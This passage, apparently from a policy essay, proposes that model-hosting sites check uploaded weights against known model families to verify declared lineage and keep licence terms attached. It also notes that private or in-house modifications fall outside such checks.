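Hosting sites can combine several of these methods. When someone uploads a model, the site could compare its weights with those of known families and check the result against the parent model the uploader declared. If the two disagreed, the site could ask for an explanation before listing the model. If the uploader had named no parent, the site could add the likely family itself. This would take honest hobbyists almost no effort and would restore some of the warnings and licence terms that disappear as models pass from one person to the next.

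It wouldn't reach a modifier who never publishes the result. If a company runs a modified model on its own servers, a regulator would need the power to inspect the system or demand its records. The main protection against someone working privately at home is whatever the original developer did before releasing the weights.
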